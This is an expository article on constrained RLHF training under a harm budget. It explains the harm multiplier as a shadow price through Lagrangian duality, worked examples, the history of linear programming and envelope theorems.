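# The harm multiplier as a shadow price: what Lagrangian duality says about trading helpfulness for harm

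## Training for helpfulness under a harm budget

A harm budget is an upper limit on how harmful a language model's responses may be on average. Training under this limit is a constrained optimisation problem, in which developers look for the most helpful model they can train that stays within the budget. A standard method for such problems replaces the limit with a penalty on each unit of harm. The size of that penalty is the Lagrange multiplier, which economists call a shadow price. Because it is measured in units of helpfulness per unit of harm, people often take it for the price of harm. Whether they are right depends on what the training problem includes.

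### Policies, scores and the KL penalty

A language model takes a prompt and produces a response, usually with some randomness. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour, researchers call such a model a policy. A policy gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x), and training shifts these probabilities. For a prompt about red wine on a carpet, a policy might give a probability of 0.6 to an answer that recommends cold water and salt, 0.3 to one that recommends bleach, and 0.1 to a refusal.

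The direction of the shift comes from preference data, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected such data for a method of the same name, short for "safe reinforcement learning from human feedback". They generated three to six responses to each prompt and had crowdworkers compare every pair, ranking the two responses independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete and well-organised answer. The complete answer is ranked as more helpful but less harmless.

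Two further models turn these rankings into numbers. A reward model gives each response a helpfulness score, r, and its developers fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people will prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap. A gap of 1 point gives 73 per cent. If the cold-water answer scores 2.5 and the refusal scores 0.5, the gap is 2 points, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the answer is 88 per cent.

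A cost model does the same for harm, giving each response a score, c, that is higher for more harmful responses. The crowdworkers also labelled every response as safe or unsafe, which let Dai and colleagues set zero as the boundary between the two. For example, the instructions for a would-be killer might score +4 and the refusal −3.

They ranked helpfulness and harm separately because a single overall ranking leaves each crowdworker to weigh one against the other privately, and the crowdworkers found the tension confusing. With separate rankings, help and harm still have to be weighed against each other, but this happens later, in training, when the two scores are combined.

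The last part of the training objective penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before training. Developers add this penalty because the reward model has learned only from the sort of responses that annotators saw, and a policy trained only to raise its score can drift towards odd text that scores well but reads badly. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the responses that the new policy produces. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent, and training changes these to 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Multiplying by the KL penalty, β, converts this into points of helpfulness. At β = 0.1, the value in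 Dai and colleagues' experiments, the penalty subtracts 0.037 points, and the gain in helpfulness outweighs it if the favoured answer scores at least about 0.09 points higher than the other.

The full problem is then:

maximise over policies π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to:  E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them, π_ref is the reference model, and τ is the harm budget. The KL term is also averaged over prompts.

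### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

This type of problem is older than language models. In a Markov decision process, a system takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a textbook by Eitan Altman, adds one or more costs and a threshold for each. For example, a delivery robot might collect a reward for every parcel but have to keep its expected battery use under a set figure. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Safe RLHF assigns both scores only at the last token, so the sequence of actions amounts to a single choice of response.

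Dai and colleagues say their method is, to their knowledge, the first to apply this framework to training from human feedback. They tested it on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and reported that harmful responses fell steeply over three rounds. They stated the problem in two versions. In the first, equation 9 of the paper, the policy maximises the average helpfulness score subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response, which means that it may not produce any unsafe response.

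Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every response stays within a harm limit, because a policy can produce an enormous number of responses and training samples only a few of them. So Dai and colleagues limited the average harm score instead (equation 10). They also added an adjustable constant, d, to control how likely harmful responses are, and required the average harm score plus d to be at most zero. The harm budget τ is therefore −d. They set τ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third, so in the later rounds the average harm score had to be at least three points below the safety threshold of zero.

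A limit on the average harm score lets very safe responses offset an unsafe one, while a limit on each response does not. If nine of ten responses have a harm score of −1 and the tenth has a score of +8, the average is −0.1. The batch passes an average limit of 0, even though a limit of 0 on each response would rule out the tenth. Lowering the average limit to −3 makes this batch fail, but a batch with nine responses at −5 and one at +8 averages −3.7 and still passes.

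This substitution also allows a single shadow price for harm. Lagrange's method attaches one multiplier to each constraint, so a limit on average harm needs only one multiplier for the whole policy, while separate limits would need one per response.

Equation 10 contains no KL penalty. Dai and colleagues introduce it only in an appendix, with the details of training. The problem set out above includes the penalty from the start because it affects which policy is best, and therefore the multiplier.

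### What the multiplier does

The Lagrangian is the expression that results when the constraint moves into the objective with a weight λ, which may be zero or positive:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c] − τ)

The last term lowers the objective when the average harm score is above the budget and raises it when the score is below. If λ is 2, a difference of half a point changes the objective by one point. Since λτ is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect which policy is best. For a fixed λ, optimizing the whole expression is therefore equivalent to training on the combined score r − λc with the usual KL penalty.

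Suppose one response to a prompt has helpfulness r = 3 and harm c = 1, and a more guarded one has r = 1.5 and c = −0.5. With λ = 0.5, their combined scores r − λc are 2.5 and 1.75, so training favours the first. With λ = 2, the scores are 1 and 2.5, so training favours the second. The order switches at λ = 1, where the first response's 1.5 extra points of helpfulness exactly offset its 1.5 extra points of harm. λ is therefore an exchange rate within the training objective, measured in points of helpfulness per point of harm.

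A developer can pick such a weight by hand and keep it fixed, which Dai and colleagues call reward shaping. Their method instead raises λ during training while the average harm score is above the budget and lowers it while the score is below. The adjustment aims for the optimal multiplier, λ*. Under suitable conditions, the best policy for the combined score r − λ*c, minus the KL penalty, is also the best policy within the budget, so the explicit limit is unnecessary. The developer chooses τ, and λ* follows from τ, the scores, the reference model and β.

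### From plywood to shadow prices

The habit of reading such weights as prices comes from economic planning. *L. V. Kantorovich* (Gardner, 1990) recounts that in 1937 engineers from the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust brought a problem to the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. They had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood, and each machine peeled each kind at its own speed. They wanted to peel as much wood as possible while keeping the output in fixed proportions, and they had no prices for the different kinds.

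Gardner simplifies the problem to two machines and two kinds of wood, which the plant needs in equal amounts. The first machine can peel 10 units of either kind. The second can peel 20 units of the first kind or 40 of the second. In the best plan, the first machine peels only the first kind and the second splits its time equally between the two, making 20 units of each in total. The plant can then get one more unit of the first kind only by giving up two units of the second, so the first kind's price is twice the second's. These prices are enough to run the plant, because the first machine creates the most value by peeling the first kind, while the second creates the same value with either and so can make up the required mix.

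In the appendices to his 1939 booklet, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, Kantorovich called these numbers resolving multipliers. By 1959 he had renamed them "objectively determined valuations". According to *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, the later name fits because the numbers arise from the problem itself and do not depend on external prices or costs. Arrow (2008), in *George Dantzig in the development of economic analysis*, reports that the Soviet authorities had meanwhile stopped the work because it resembled "bourgeois" economics. Western researchers had to rediscover the same mathematics.

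In the 1940s, George Dantzig and others developed linear programming, the study of how to maximise a linear quantity under linear limits, prompted by the United States Air Force's scheduling problems. The theory pairs every limit with a "dual variable". In June 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans held a conference that brought the mathematicians and economists together. According to Arrow, the conference made clear that dual variables were what economists called prices, or more properly "efficiency prices". Koopmans, who shared the Nobel prize with Kantorovich, credits Paul Samuelson's 1949 work alongside his own with using the linear model to study how prices guide the allocation of resources in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975).

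That lecture attributes the phrase "shadow prices" to "Western literature" without naming an inventor. Koopmans explains that Kantorovich's valuations are in general first derivatives. Each is the rate at which the lowest attainable cost falls as a little more of some good becomes available. A good that is not used up has a price of zero. The encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices* defines the term the same way for any constrained problem, as the change in the best attainable objective after a small change in a constraint, and identifies it with the Lagrange multiplier.

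*On Some Works of Kantorovich, Koopmans and Others* criticizes Koopmans for conflating resolving multipliers, duality and efficiency prices, which it says needed separate examination. Gardner also holds that resolving multipliers differ mathematically from Lagrange's, because the plywood problem has corners and the classical method needs smooth curves. Later theory covers both cases, though a price may not be unique at a corner. In business, managers usually take a shadow price as the most they should pay for one more unit of a resource. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that this can lead to wrong decisions, because some of the costs of using that unit may already have been subtracted from the price.

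By the 1960s planners were applying the term "shadow price" well beyond machines and timber. In a discussion printed in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one participant remarks that the designers of a road may need shadow prices for saving time or saving lives. The economist Erich Schneider answers that he had understood the term to mean the prices firms calculate for internal deliveries. Koopmans says he is all for the term, but that the theory behind it covers fewer cases than people are ready to apply it to. His example is a choice between large indivisible things, such as whether to build one fertiliser plant or two.

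### The inference from multiplier to worth

A price for saved lives in road design and a price for harm in a language model are both numbers that solve a planning problem, and it is easy to read either one as a statement of what something is worth. Suppose a developer trains a model under a harm budget, reports a multiplier of 2, and concludes that one unit of harm is worth two units of helpfulness. This argument has four premises.

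1. The reported number is the optimal multiplier, λ*, of the stated problem: maximise the average helpfulness score less the KL charge, with the average harm score at most τ.
2. That multiplier is the helpfulness gained per unit of extra budget. With λ* = 2, raising τ by 0.1 would gain about 0.2.
3. The two scores measure helpfulness and harm, so that a point on either scale stands for a definite amount of the thing itself.
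4. The rate at which training can trade harm for helpfulness is the rate at which people should value one against the other.

Conclusion: a unit of harm is worth λ* units of helpfulness.

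## The dual problem and the price that replaces the budget

The optimal multiplier, λ*, solves a second optimisation problem called the dual. The original problem is to find the policy with the highest value within the harm budget, and the dual is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest upper bound on that value. When this bound equals the highest value, a penalty of λ* per unit of harm can replace the budget.

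### A prompt with three responses

Suppose someone asks a model how to open a locked door without the key. The model can refuse, explain in general terms how locks work and recommend a locksmith, or give full instructions.

| Response | Helpfulness (r) | Harm (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious answer | 6 | 1 |
| Full answer | 9 | 4 |

The example has no KL penalty, and the policy may choose among the responses at random, so a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1. The value function, V(τ), is the highest average helpfulness that any policy can reach with an average harm score of at most τ.

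With a budget of 0, the policy must always refuse. Cautious answers give 6 points of helpfulness per point of harm, while full answers give only 2.25. For budgets up to 1, the best policy therefore answers cautiously with probability τ and refuses otherwise, so V(τ) = 6τ. At τ = 1, every response is a cautious answer. Above that, helpfulness can increase only by replacing cautious answers with full ones, and each replacement adds 3 points of helpfulness and 3 of harm. So V(τ) = 6 + (τ − 1) up to τ = 4, where every response is a full answer. For larger budgets, V(τ) stays at 9.

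At τ = 2, for example, the best policy gives the full answer one third of the time and the cautious answer two thirds of the time. Its average harm score is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, and its average helpfulness is 3 + 4 = 7.

### An upper bound from every multiplier

The dual function, g(λ), is the best value of the Lagrangian at a given λ:

g(λ) = max over policies π of  E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c] − τ)

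The maximum is over all policies, including those that exceed the budget. Weak duality is the fact that g(λ) is never lower than V(τ), whichever λ ≥ 0 one picks. To prove it, write J(π) for E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) and take any policy π within the budget:

J(π) ≤ J(π) − λ · (E[c] − τ), because λ ≥ 0 and E[c] − τ ≤ 0.

J(π) − λ · (E[c] − τ) ≤ g(λ), because g(λ) is the maximum over all policies.

Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, give the same proof for minimisation problems, where it gives a lower bound instead of an upper bound. The proof assumes nothing about the objective or the constraint, so the bound holds for any choice of either.

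The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that makes this bound as low as possible. In the example, a mixture of responses can't have a higher combined score than the best response in it, so only the three single responses need checking. With τ = 2:

g(λ) = max(0, 6 − λ, 9 − 4λ) + 2λ

| λ | Refuse | Cautious | Full | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
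| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −15 | 12 |

The middle columns show the combined score r − λc. The full answer scores highest up to λ = 1, and the bound falls as 9 − 2λ. The cautious answer scores highest from λ = 1 to λ = 6, and the bound rises as 6 + λ. Above λ = 6, refusal scores highest and the bound is 2λ. The bound is lowest at λ* = 1, where g = 7. By weak duality, no policy within the budget can average more than 7 points of helpfulness. A mixture of one third full answers and two thirds cautious answers reaches 7, so it is optimal.

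### When the bound is exact

Strong duality holds when the lowest bound equals V(τ), which is not true for every problem. If the model had to commit to a single response to the prompt, the best choice at τ = 2 would be the cautious answer, with a helpfulness score of 6. The lowest bound would still be 7, so the duality gap would be 1.

Mixing closes this gap because it makes V concave, which means a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. If a fair coin decides whether the best policy for budget τ₁ or the best policy for budget τ₂ produces the response, the average harm score is at most halfway between τ₁ and τ₂, and the average helpfulness is exactly halfway between V(τ₁) and V(τ₂). The best policy for the halfway budget must do at least as well. A biased coin gives the same result for every other point in between. The argument still works with a KL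 penalty, because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average divergence of its parts.

*Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, a RAND Corporation paper by Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), describes how mixing turns a problem with a finite list of options into a linear program. The unknowns become the probabilities of the options, and the average scores are linear in those probabilities. The best plan then needs to mix at most one more option than there are limits, so a single harm budget requires at most two. Brooks and Geoffrion added that where randomising makes practical sense, the planner should have posed the problem that way from the start. Randomising makes sense for language models because they ordinarily produce their responses by sampling.

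Because V is concave, one can draw a straight line that touches its graph at the chosen budget and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of such a line is an optimal multiplier. In the example, the line through (2, 7) with slope 1 runs along the middle stretch of V and stays above the rest. This fails only if the line has to be vertical, which leaves no finite multiplier. Slater's condition rules that out by requiring some policy to have an average harm score strictly below τ. V then has a value to the left of τ, and a vertical line at τ can't stay above it.

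*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) both assume this condition for language-model policies and derive strong duality from it. In the example, the condition holds at τ = 2, since always refusing gives an average harm score of 0. It fails at τ = 0, because no response has a negative harm score. Linear programs are an exception, since a policy that just meets the limit is enough for strong duality, as Rosenberg explains in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*. The example is a linear program, so its primal and dual values still agree at τ = 0, but every λ from 6 upwards is optimal and there is no single shadow price. If the example had a KL penalty, no finite λ would be optimal at τ = 0, because any finite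 λ would leave some probability on the harmful responses.

Strong duality also settles what happens when the policy leaves part of the budget unused. Let π* be the best policy within the budget. Both inequalities in the proof of weak duality become equalities for π* and λ*, and from the first of them:

λ* · (E[c] − τ) = 0

One of the two factors must be zero, so λ* can be positive only if the policy uses the whole budget. This condition is called complementary slackness, and it generalizes Koopmans's rule that a good that is not used up has a price of zero. At τ = 5, the example's best policy always gives the full answer, with a harm score of 4. One unit of budget is left over, so λ* is zero, even though the answer is as harmful as before. *L3Ms* (2024), which applies multipliers to language-model training, describes a larger multiplier as the mark of a more important constraint. This is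 "importance" in a narrow sense, since a limit on a very serious harm gets a multiplier of zero if the best policy stays below it anyway.

### Charging for harm instead of limiting it

The second equality implies that π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, and therefore also the average of r − λ*c, less any KL penalty. A developer who knows λ* can replace the budget with a penalty of λ* per unit of harm.

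A wrongly chosen charge still leads to an optimal policy, but for a different budget. Hugh Everett proved this in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), for any objective over any set of options. Suppose a policy maximises the average of r − λc and has an average harm score of h. A policy with more helpfulness and no more harm would have a higher average, so no such policy exists, and the first policy is optimal for a budget of h. In the example, the best response at λ = 2 is the cautious answer, which is optimal for τ = 1, but the developer wanted τ = 2.

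Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but he did not promise that it would find one for every budget. Suppose the model has a fourth response with r = 7 and c = 3, and mixing is not allowed. This is the best single response for a budget of 3. But it outscores the cautious answer only when λ is below 0.5, and the full answer only when λ is above 2, so no value of λ selects it. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* identifies the same limit in problems with yes-or-no choices, where multipliers can reach only the corner points of the set of solutions. If mixing is allowed, the fourth response is unnecessary, because giving the cautious answer one third of the time and the full answer two thirds of the time averages 8 points for the same harm.

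Finding λ* means searching over a single number. As λ rises, the average harm score of the best policy never increases. In the example it is 4 when λ is below 1, 1 when λ is between 1 and 6, and 0 when λ is above 6. If the harm is above the budget, λ is too low, and if it is below, λ is too high. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this to find λ* by repeatedly halving an interval, using sampled responses to a small set of prompts. They leave the language model unchanged. For each new prompt it generates several complete responses, and their method picks the one with the highest r − λ*c. Huang and colleagues also estimate λ* first, from responses the reference model has already produced, and then train once on the combined score. They don't have to retrain the model each time λ changes, and they can reuse the scored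 responses for other budgets.

In the three-response example, however, λ* alone does not determine the policy. At λ* = 1, the cautious and full answers both have a combined score of 5, so every mixture of the two is a maximiser. Training with λ = 1 could therefore produce a model that always gives the full answer, with twice the permitted harm. Slightly raising λ would make every answer cautious and leave half the budget unused, while slightly lowering it would make every answer full. The budget determines the proportions, because only a mixture of two thirds cautious and one third full answers has an average harm score of 2.

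Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a multi-step problem where an agent must divide its time between regions. The problem has no duality gap, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent meets its quotas. They therefore keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent runs, so that it alternates between policies and meets the quotas over time. A KL penalty prevents ties like the one at λ* = 1, because each λ then has a single best policy, for which Huang and colleagues give an explicit formula.

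### One price for every prompt

Since one multiplier covers the whole policy, harm has the same weight on every prompt. Once λ* is fixed, the policy maximizes the average of r − λ*c by maximizing it on each prompt separately. Everett considered his method particularly suitable for dividing limited resources among independent activities, and prompts are independent in this sense when the policy can change its response to one without affecting its responses to the others.

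Suppose half of users ask about the locked door and half ask about the dose of a medicine. For the medicine prompt, the model can refuse (r = 0, c = 0) or answer (r = 8, c = 4). The budget is τ = 1.5. If each prompt had its own limit of 1.5, the best average helpfulness would be 6.5 for the door and 3 for the medicine, or 4.75 overall. At those limits, an extra point of harm adds 1 point of helpfulness on the door prompt and 2 on the medicine prompt, so moving half a point of harm from the door prompt to the medicine prompt raises the overall average to 5. The model then always gives the cautious answer to the door prompt and answers the medicine prompt half the time.

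A penalty of λ* = 2 per point of harm produces this division. For the door prompt, moving from a cautious to a full answer adds only 1 point of helpfulness per point of harm, less than the penalty, so the model doesn't give the full answer. For the medicine prompt, answering adds exactly 2 points per point of harm, so answering and refusing tie. More generally, if an extra point of harm added more helpfulness on one prompt than on another, shifting some harm to the first prompt would raise average helpfulness without changing average harm. The best policy leaves no such shift available. A developer who accepts the two scores and the budget can therefore use λ* to allot harm to the prompts where it adds the most helpfulness.

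λ* depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the responses. If nine in ten users ask about the door, the same budget of 1.5 allows an answer to every medicine question, a full answer to some door questions and a cautious answer to the rest, and λ* falls to 1. Suppose a developer fixes λ at 1 and the share of medicine questions then grows to half. The model still always answers them, and the average harm score is at least 2.5, well over the budget. Chittepu and colleagues caution that their own estimate may be sensitive to such a mismatch between the prompts used to set λ and those the model later receives.

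A shared budget also lets good behaviour on one prompt offset bad behaviour on another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average harm was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the same objection for deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the prompts and gains from a single unsafe response whatever the average is.

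Peng and colleagues replaced every negative harm score with zero, so that very safe responses could not offset harmful ones, and required the average of the new scores to be at most zero. Every response then has to be safe, and in their experiment the number of unsafe responses fell. But the average can no longer be below zero, so no policy can keep it strictly below the limit, and Slater's condition no longer guarantees a finite harm multiplier.

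## Why the optimal multiplier is a marginal gain

If the optimal multiplier is 2, a slightly larger harm budget should gain two points of helpfulness per point of extra harm. Calculus gives a short proof of this, the second premise of the argument from multiplier to worth, when everything in the problem varies smoothly. A second proof uses strong duality and also covers problems with corners, such as the locked-door example. For problems with corners, the premise holds in a weaker form, in which λ* bounds how much helpfulness a change in the budget can gain or lose.

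### The envelope argument

Suppose a model can vary only the level of detail in its answers, x, from 0 to 4. Its helpfulness score is 8x − x² and its harm score is x. For a harm budget τ of up to 4, the best choice is x = τ, so V(τ) = 8τ − τ². At τ = 2, V is 12. The optimal multiplier λ* is the weight λ on harm at which x = 2 maximises 8x − x² − λx. The slope of that expression is 8 − 2x − λ, which is zero at x = 2 when λ = 4, so λ* = 4.

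Raising the budget to 2.1 increases V to 12.39. The gain is 0.39, slightly less than the 0.4 that a price of 4 implies. To see where the gain comes from, write out the Lagrangian at λ = 4:

8x − x² − 4(x − τ)

With x = 2 and τ = 2, this equals 12. Raising τ to 2.1 while x stays at 2 adds exactly 0.4. Moving x to 2.1 then subtracts only 0.01, because the curve is flat at its top, where x = 2. If the budget rises by only 0.01, the first effect is 0.04 and the second is 0.0001. A budget change ten times smaller makes the second effect a hundred times smaller, so it drops out of the rate of change.

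The general argument has the same form. Write C(π) for the average harm score of a policy π, J(π) for its average helpfulness less the KL charge, and π_τ for the best policy at budget τ. If the best policy uses the whole budget, the penalty term is zero and V(τ) equals the Lagrangian:

V(τ) = J(π_τ) − λ* · (C(π_τ) − τ)

When τ rises slightly, three things on the right-hand side change. The policy adjusts, but this has no first-order effect, because π_τ maximises the Lagrangian. The multiplier also changes, but it multiplies C(π_τ) − τ, which is zero. That leaves τ itself, which appears with a coefficient of λ*. So:

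V′(τ) = λ*

If the best policy leaves some of the budget unused, both sides are zero.

Economists call this the envelope theorem. *Classical Envelope Theorem* (Border, 2015) states a version for constrained problems that requires the objective and the constraints to have continuous derivatives. It also requires the best choice to lie in the interior of the set of options, where it can move a little in every direction. The locked-door example violates this second requirement at τ = 2, because the best policy there never refuses and a refusal probability can't go below zero. Yet the slope of V at that point still equals λ*, and both are 1.

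The envelope formula still holds because it doesn't depend on the shape of the set of options. Milgrom and Segal (2002) showed in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that it holds wherever the value function has a derivative. Sinander (2019) proved a result in the other direction in *The converse envelope theorem*, also without assuming any structure on the options. In that result, the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition on the choices.

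### A bound from strong duality

The more general proof compares the current harm budget, τ, with any other budget, τ′. Let π′ be the best policy for τ′, and let g be the dual function at τ.

V(τ) = g(λ*), by strong duality.

g(λ*) ≥ J(π′) − λ* · (C(π′) − τ), because g(λ*) is the maximum over all policies, including π′.

J(π′) − λ* · (C(π′) − τ) ≥ J(π′) − λ* · (τ′ − τ), because C(π′) ≤ τ′ and λ* ≥ 0.

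J(π′) = V(τ′), because π′ is the best policy for τ′.

Combining the four lines and rearranging gives:

V(τ′) ≤ V(τ) + λ* · (τ′ − τ)

Boyd and colleagues give this inequality in section 5.6 of their textbook for minimisation problems, where it gives a lower bound. The right-hand side is the line that touches the graph of V at τ. The inequality holds for any budget, however far above or below τ.

The proof needs strong duality, though only in its first line. If the model in the locked-door example has to commit to a single response, there is a duality gap of 1 at τ = 2, where V is 6 and λ* is 1. The inequality would then imply that V(4) is at most 8. But a budget of 4 allows the full answer, which scores 9, so the bound is too low by 1, the size of the duality gap.

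With strong duality in place, the inequality gives a limit on each side. For a small positive h, setting τ′ = τ + h and then τ′ = τ − h gives:

(V(τ + h) − V(τ)) / h ≤ λ*

(V(τ) − V(τ − h)) / h ≥ λ*

Extra budget therefore gains at most λ* per unit, and a cut costs at least λ* per unit. As h shrinks, the first ratio approaches the slope of V just to the right of τ, and the second approaches the slope just to the left. Both slopes exist because V is concave, provided τ is above the lowest achievable average harm. So λ* lies between them:

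right slope of V at τ ≤ λ* ≤ left slope of V at τ

If V has a derivative at τ, the two slopes are equal and λ* must equal their shared value. This proves the envelope formula again, without assuming that the policy changes smoothly. If the slopes differ, every number between them is an optimal multiplier, because a line with that slope touches the graph at τ and stays on or above it elsewhere.

Mathematicians call the slope of such a line a supergradient of V, or a subgradient in a minimisation problem, where the line lies below the graph. *Lagrange Multipliers and Subderivatives of Optimal Value Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Rockafellar, 1982) extended this interpretation to nonconvex problems using generalised subgradients, which describe how a function changes near a point where it may have neither a derivative nor a touching line.

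### Two prices at a kink

In the locked-door example, V(τ) rises by 6 per unit up to τ = 1, then by 1 per unit up to τ = 4, and is flat after that.

At τ = 1 the best policy always gives the cautious answer, and V is 6. Raising the budget to 1.1 lets the model replace a few cautious answers with full ones, which gains 0.1. Lowering it to 0.9 forces the model to replace some cautious answers with refusals, which costs 0.6. The right slope is 1 and the left slope is 6, so every λ from 1 to 6 is optimal. The dual function confirms this:

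g(λ) = max(0, 6 − λ, 9 − 4λ) + λ

For λ between 1 and 6, the middle term, which belongs to the cautious answer, is the largest, so the dual bound is g(λ) = (6 − λ) + λ = 6 throughout the range.

This example has no single shadow price. Raising the budget by 0.1 increases helpfulness by 0.1, while lowering it by 0.1 reduces helpfulness by 0.6. The value λ* = 3 is a correct solution of the dual problem, but a developer who used it to predict these changes would expect 0.3 in both directions.

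Optimisation software can hide this. The MOSEK solver's manual, *Sensitivity Analysis*, explains that in a linear program the optimal value is piecewise linear in a constraint's limit, and that the shadow price is its gradient. A common way to compute the price starts from one optimal "basis", the set of variables that the solver does not fix at their limits. The solver finds the interval of budgets over which that basis stays optimal and reports the slope there. The manual warns that this method takes little computation but may mislead, because the optimal basic solution may not be unique. At τ = 1 in the example, the solver could report a price of 6 or 1, depending on which optimal basis it uses. The price is 6 for a basis that mixes refusals with cautious answers, which is valid for budgets from 0 to 1, and 1 for a basis that mixes cautious with full answers, which is valid from 1 to 4.

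Which multiplier a developer needs depends on whether they plan to relax or tighten a budget. For a single budget, the smallest optimal multiplier gives the gain from relaxing it, and the largest gives the loss from tightening it. Bertsekas (2004), in *Lagrange Multipliers with Optimal Sensitivity Properties in Constrained Optimization*, proved a more general version of the result for relaxing a budget. When several sets of multipliers are optimal, the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives the best rate of improvement per unit by which a solution exceeds the limits. The theorem doesn't require the value function to be continuous.

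### Large changes

Even where the multiplier is unique, it describes only the effect of small changes in the budget. At τ = 2 the slope of V is 1 on both sides, so λ* = 1. The table compares the value this multiplier implies for other budgets, 7 + (τ′ − 2), with the actual V(τ′).

| New budget (τ′) | Value implied by λ* = 1 | Actual V(τ′) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
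| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Cutting the budget from 2 to 0 lowers helpfulness by 7 points, while a multiplier of 1 implies a loss of 2. Raising the budget from 2 to 5 adds 2 points, while the multiplier implies a gain of 3. As the inequality requires, the multiplier understates the loss from a large cut and overstates the gain from a large increase.

Between 1 and 4 the price is exact because V is a straight line there. V is straight because there are only three responses and no KL penalty. A KL penalty generally curves V wherever the budget limits the policy, so the price is exact only in the limit as the change shrinks to zero. In general, λ* bounds the effect of a large change but rarely equals it.

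People often define a shadow price by a change of one unit, which makes it easy to overlook that the multiplier is a marginal gain. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) defines it this way and gives an example in which raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the optimum from 8 to 10, for a shadow price of 2. The notes add that in practice the change is more like a step from 5000 to 5001, so the shadow price measures a rate of change, like a derivative. Harm scores are closer to the step from 5 to 6, because Dai and colleagues' budgets were 0 and −3, which makes a single point a large change. At τ = 0.5 in the locked-door example, λ* is 6, but one more unit of budget raises V by only 3.5, from 3 to 6.5.

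A developer who knows the optimal multiplier at two budgets can bound how much the best achievable objective changes between them. If the budget rises from τ to τ′, the gain is at most λ*(τ) · (τ′ − τ), by the inequality at τ, and at least λ*(τ′) · (τ′ − τ), by the inequality at τ′. When Dai and colleagues lowered their budget from 0 to −3, they also continued training from a changed model. Had everything else stayed fixed, the best achievable objective would have fallen by at least three times the multiplier at 0 and at most three times the multiplier at −3.

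The exact effect is the sum of the prices along the way. In the locked-door example, going from a budget of 0 to 2 passes through one unit priced at 6 and one priced at 1, which add up to 7. Going from 2 to 5 passes through two units priced at 1 and one priced at 0, which add up to 2. In general this sum is an integral:

V(τ′) − V(τ) = ∫ λ*(t) dt, from t = τ to t = τ′

Kinks don't affect the integral because they are single points. The formula requires V to be absolutely continuous, which means that integrating its slope recovers the function. Milgrom and Segal give conditions for absolute continuity that don't require the best choice to vary continuously.

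The helpfulness gained from the last unit of harm can be very different from the average gain per unit. At τ = 2, the model gains 7 points of helpfulness over always refusing and has an average harm score of 2. The average gain is 3.5 points of helpfulness per point of harm, while the multiplier, which is the marginal gain, is 1. Using the multiplier to estimate how much helpfulness users would lose if the developer ruled out all harm therefore gives too low an answer.

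### Several budgets

A developer may want separate limits on different kinds of harm, such as break-ins and medical injuries. Each limit then has its own average harm score C_k, its own budget τ_k and its own multiplier λ_k, and the Lagrangian subtracts λ_k · (C_k − τ_k) for each of them. The proof of the inequality works as before:

V(τ′) ≤ V(τ) + Σ λ_k* · (τ′_k − τ_k)

With two budgets, the touching line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* proves that this hyperplane exists using the supporting hyperplane theorem, which it calls "geometrically obvious, but some work to prove". Where V has a derivative, λ_k* is the marginal gain from relaxing budget k while the others stay fixed.

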